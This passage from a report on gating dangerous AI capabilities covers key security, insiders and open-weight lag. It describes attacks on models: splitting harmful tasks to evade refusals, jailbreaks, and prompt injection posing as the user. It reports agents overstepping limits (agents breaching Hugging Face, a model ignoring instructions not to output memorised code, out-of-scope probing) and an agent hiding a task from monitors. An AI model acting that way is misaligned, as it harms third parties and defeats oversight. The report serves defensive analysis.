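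Adding a new key to the existing model might be quicker, but the old key could still work. The developer would have to train the model to refuse the old key and then check that it does. On a hosted service, ordinary software could block any prompt containing the old key in the meantime. This block would be enough if the model accepted only the exact string, which SudoLM's tests didn't establish.

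A hosted service can avoid most of these problems by never giving users the trained key. It could check each user's login and add the key to the prompt itself, so revoking someone's access would only require changing their account. The company would still have to retrain the model if the key leaked from its own systems. Access would also depend mostly on the service's software rather than on the model's training.

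#### Keys to released weights

Nobody can revoke a key that works on a downloaded model. Anyone who has El Feghali and colleagues' permutation key and the public file can run the restricted version, and no company software checks whether they still have permission. The developer can release a new version with a different key, but the old file and key will still work. A customer who got the key legitimately can also keep using the model after losing the right to do so.

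The key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the capability is dangerous. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking the key each year, 100 holders have a 63% chance of at least one leak over ten years, the same as 1,000 holders over one year. A developer could keep the number of holders very small, but would then lose much of the benefit of releasing the weights.

Revoking a key, however quickly, can't take back answers that a thief already has. The laboratories that trained their models on Claude's output used their accounts only to collect such answers.

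### Which countermeasure addresses which leak?

The usual countermeasures either make a key harder to steal or shorten how long a stolen key is useful. The ratings below are judgements about how much each would help on a hosted service.

| Leak | Phishing-resistant login | Short-lived credentials | Binding to a device or organisation | Usage monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from code or a device | Little | A lot | A lot for copied keys | Some |
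| Account takeover | A lot | Some | A lot | Some |
| Sharing and resale | Some | Little | Some | A lot at high volume |
| False identity at enrolment | None | None | Little | A lot at high volume |
| Contractor or partner | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Exposure in prompts or logs | None | A lot | A lot | Some |

Phishing-resistant login, which OpenAI now requires for Daybreak, mainly prevents account takeovers. It doesn't protect an API key left in published code, because a program can use the key without logging in. It also may not protect an access token copied after the owner has logged in.

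**Short-lived credentials** limit the damage from both of those leaks. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last month's logs. Moore's planted keys attracted some attackers within hours, so the lifetime would have to be short. But a program usually needs a longer-lasting credential to obtain the short-lived ones, and anyone who steals that can keep renewing access. An expiry date at least ensures that a contractor's access ends with the contract, even if nobody remembers to revoke the credential.

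**Binding** a credential to a device means the service also requires proof generated with a secret stored in that device, so a copied token fails on any other computer. A company can similarly accept requests only from an organisation's own network, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither check helps much against an attacker working through the victim's own computer or network. An account holder can also resell access by keeping the device, submitting other people's requests and sending back the answers.

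**Usage monitoring** is the only one of the four that does much against false identities, since the other three protect an account for whoever opened it. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CNBC that suspicious accounts may send thousands of requests where a normal user would send a few dozen. Resellers try to hide this pattern by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Klein thinks stopping the problem completely would be very hard, but slowing it down is worthwhile.

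Monitoring is much weaker against someone who wants only a few answers. A thief who used a virologist's account to ask several questions about viral surface proteins would create no spike in traffic, and the questions would look like the virologist's ordinary work. Spending caps, which the security company BreachLock recommended after the OpenCode breach, have the same weakness. A cap low enough to stop a handful of questions would also keep the virologist from doing her work.

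## What can a gate not prevent even when the keys are safe?

Suppose the virologist herself asked about viral surface proteins because she was planning an attack. Nobody would have stolen a key, and every check would work as the company intended. Her certificate confirms her identity and training, but not her intentions.

### Authorised users who mean harm

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had permission to handle the bacteria. He had died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the department was right, a gate that checked identity, training and employer would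 have let him through.

According to the department, the laboratory's door records showed that Ivins had worked unusually late in the weeks before the letters. Late work isn't suspicious in itself, so investigators could make sense of this only afterwards.

Logs of a model's use may deter a user who expects investigators to trace the harm back to the account. But the crime may hold no evidence that a model was used, so investigators would need some other reason to suspect the user. Logs would also do little to deter someone whose government approves of the work.

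Logs help more if someone reads them in time, and a gate makes that easier by keeping the number of users small. A company can reasonably stop or investigate only a small share of honest activity, so a key measure in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) is the share of misuse that a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 approved users mean harm, and that a monitor flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else (all invented figures). It would flag 4 harmful users and about 50 innocent ones, few enough for a small team to review. On a public service with 100 million users, the same false-alarm rate would flag about a million innocent people. The monitor would probably catch less than 80% of harmful users who are expert insiders, though, because their harmful requests look so much like their ordinary work.

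Narrow permissions limit the kinds of harm an insider can do. A virologist who can't get exploit code from the model can't use her account to attack a hospital's computers. But she needs virology answers for her job, and those are the answers she is best able to misuse.

Even experts may have something to learn from a model. Wybitul cites a 2025 study by Götting and colleagues, which found that frontier models had more tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out) than 94% of expert virologists. For the few most dangerous requests, a company could require a second approved person to agree, as some laboratories and banks do. An insider would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague, but honest users would have to wait for approval.

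### Harmless-looking pieces

Someone without a certificate may be able to bypass the gate by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. The gate checks each question separately, but the harm comes from combining the answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators split a cyberattack into subtasks and ran them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, over many interactions.

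Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains from splitting. Their attacker has a weak model that refuses nothing, and can also send text to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. If $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that the weak model completes alone, and $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, the uplift is

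$$
\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).
$$

The tasks were 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. The table shows the percentage the attacker got right. For jailbreaks and splitting, it gives the best result among the methods tried.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
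| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks fairly well, but when the attacker split questions into pieces, it answered enough pieces for the attacker to get half the questions right. Training a model to resist jailbreaks may therefore do little to prevent splitting attacks.

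These results are less dramatic than they look. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, so the uplift from GPT-5 would be nearer 25 points than 50. Brown and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, which is a weaker test of correctness than having an expert check it.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested newer models as agents, which are language models that run in a loop and at each step either write text or use a software tool. They gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records in a simulated company, both whole and split into an average of six pieces. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the same tasks were split, those six refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of them.

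The six agents fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks, but 43% to 68% of the split ones. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake with the software. A small model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none, so the stronger agents were adding ability that the small model lacked.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to be easy to split, so the results don't show how many real crimes would be easy to split. They also cleared the conversation after each piece, as if the attacker had opened a new account. A monitor that kept a history of each user might do better.

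Wybitul's answer is to gate the pieces as well. If even borderline questions about pathogens require verification, an attacker gains nothing by asking only borderline questions. The attacker also needs every piece, which now becomes a disadvantage. If the gate independently stops each piece with probability $q$, all $n$ pieces get through with probability

$$
(1-q)^n.
$$

In the experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, safety filters flagged about 3% of the pieces as harmful. At that rate, six pieces would all get through 83% of the time. If the gate stopped 80% of pieces, all six would get through less than 0.01% of the time. But an attacker can reword a question and try again. With ten independent attempts at each piece, the chance of getting all six through rises to about 50%, so the gate would also have to limit repeated attempts.

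Wybitul's estimate that 0.85% of queries would need verification covers only pathogens. The pieces in the simulated company were actions like reading a database table or uploading a file, and a gate that covered them would also cover much ordinary office work. Wybitul's remedy is more promising for pathogen biology, where many of the pieces still belong to a recognisable specialist field, than for fraud or computer crime.

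Brown and colleagues suggest also examining each user's recent requests together and blocking the user if the requests add up to something harmful, an approach they describe as promising. Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. A gate makes it harder to use several accounts, because each extra one needs another real person or another convincing false identity. It can't help when the attacker uses several companies' models, unless those companies compare what they see.

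### Users who share their answers

Approved users can also divide a task among themselves. Suppose a company allows one person to get detailed answers about virology and another to get them about chemistry, but wouldn't allow either person to get both. If the two share their answers, each will have both kinds.

Vanagas and colleagues give a formal account of this problem. In their nested-rank design, each user has a setting $c_u$ that fixes a level for every adjustable part of the model, which we can think of as a dial. For a group $T$, they take the highest level that any member has on each dial $\kappa$:

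$$
c_T(\kappa) = \max_{u \in T} c_u(\kappa).
$$

This combined setting is called the join. If the company withholds a subject from every member of the group, Vanagas and colleagues require that the subject also be out of reach at $c_T$, so checking each member's own setting isn't enough.

Suppose a model has two dials that go up to 10, and needs both high to answer virology questions. One user's setting is $(3, 10)$ and another's is $(10, 4)$. Neither user can get virology answers, but the join of their settings is $(10, 10)$, the unrestricted model.

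The join is a cautious standard, and a real group may not reach it. Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group does at least as well on any subject as its best member on that subject, because that member can answer for everyone. But nobody in the group can run the model at $(10, 10)$, and two people who each get poor virology answers may still have poor answers after sharing them. The proof also doesn't limit how well the group can do, since people can sometimes combine several answers to work out something that isn't in any of them.

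The restrictions in the experiment were already weak, and the joins weakened them further. At the join of the biology and chemistry settings, accuracy on new questions fell by 3.0 points in biology and 1.2 points in chemistry, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 points without the join. Every join that included the cybersecurity setting was identical to the unrestricted model, because the restrictions had turned down different dials.

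A company can avoid part of this problem by applying the same biology restriction to everyone who lacks permission for biology. If none of those users has a dial above the restriction's level for that dial, no join of their settings does either. In the two-dial example, both users would have $(3, 10)$, so combining their settings would change nothing. The company could still turn down other dials for users who lack other permissions.

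That doesn't help with the virologist and the chemist, because the formal requirement covers only subjects that the company withholds from every member. The company would also have to withhold the combination of virology and chemistry from both of them, and notice when two accounts were contributing to one project. Anthropic caught coordinated accounts partly through shared payment methods, but two real colleagues would each pay separately. They would also look like any honest research team, whose members work together because they know different things.

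### Models without a gate

An attacker may not need the gated model if an open-weight model can do the same job. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believe it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, and he agrees.

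The main reply is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so a gate at least delays attackers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its general index of ability by an average of four months since January. On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's later figure, from October.

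| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for cybersecurity has fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure was about three months in October 2025. AISI also trusts its simulated attacks less than its short tasks, because it has fewer simulated attacks.

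Results vary even more between individual tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its small group of partners, so judging by that test, the restriction delayed wider access to similar capability by about that long.

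Anthropic ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in the case for controlled access. But a security company's test was even more favourable to open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, more than any closed model tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

Government testers have found wider gaps. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint UK–US evaluation, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. So open-weight models may already be good enough for some attacks while still months behind on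 others, a difference that a single figure for the lag doesn't show.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model also faces fewer refusals. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the company Irregular gave it but completed only three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

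### What is a delay worth?

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do before attackers catch up. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose such a model reveals many flaws at once, and defenders fix them so that the number left halves at regular intervals. The halving times below are invented.

| Time to fix half of what remains | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
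|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 94% | 99% |
| 3 months | 60% | 80% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% |

A browser maker with automatic updates might belong in the first row, and a hospital with old equipment in the last. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The hospital would benefit more from faster repairs than from three extra months of delay. If it halved its remaining flaws every three months instead of every twelve, it would fix 60% of them in four months instead of 21%.

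A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers to build working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Fixing flaws quickly isn't enough if the fixes take weeks to reach users.

Some rival laboratories trained on answers from Anthropic's public models. If a gate keeps them from doing the same with the newest model, it may also lengthen the delay before open-weight models match that model.

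The delay becomes more valuable as the capability gap between successive models grows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. AISI warns that the earlier lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps.

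The specialised figures here all concern cybersecurity, and AISI says they don't support conclusions about other abilities. In biology, a few months may give less protection, because no one can distribute protection against a new virus overnight, as they can with a software update.

### Agents that carry a user's authority

A gate on a chatbot checks the person asking. When an approved user hands work to an agent, the agent acts with that user's permissions, so every request it sends has a valid key.

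An attacker can exploit an agent that runs under an honest user's key without trying to get past the gate. The agent may read a web page or an email that contains the attacker's instructions and follow them as if they came from the user, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a test with 97 ordinary tasks in which the strongest injected text claimed to be from the user. This resembles the false claims people type into a chat window, except that the request carries the honest user's key.

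An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody wants it to. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

Smaller breaches turn up in routine tests. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answer. In the security test it won, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. Infosecurity Magazine notes that an attacker wouldn't mind this, but a defender's agent might touch systems it had no permission to test.

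Even a low failure rate leads to breaches when agents do many tasks. If an agent strays on 4.5% of tasks, independently each time, there is a 99% chance that it strays at least once in 100 tasks. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Cyber without special safety instructions, the chance is about 7%. The tests measured different things, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the two models, but even the lower rate would produce about 7 breaches in 10,000 tasks.

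Because the agent may be mistaken or misled, the most reliable protection is to limit what it can do. A security team can give its agent a key that works only for one job, and use ordinary software to block every network address that the job doesn't need. An injected instruction to attack another company would then fail even if the agent tried to obey it, provided the block held. The software could also ask the user to approve any step that is hard to undo.

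These limits are least effective when the harmful action looks like part of the job. An agent that repairs code needs permission to change code, so it could also follow an injected instruction to add a flaw. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several separate code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the agent's history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

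Irregular recommends testing how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its actions. A company could also separate the agent that reads outside material from the one that holds the key. But the first agent still has to summarize its findings for the second, and that summary may include the attacker's instructions.
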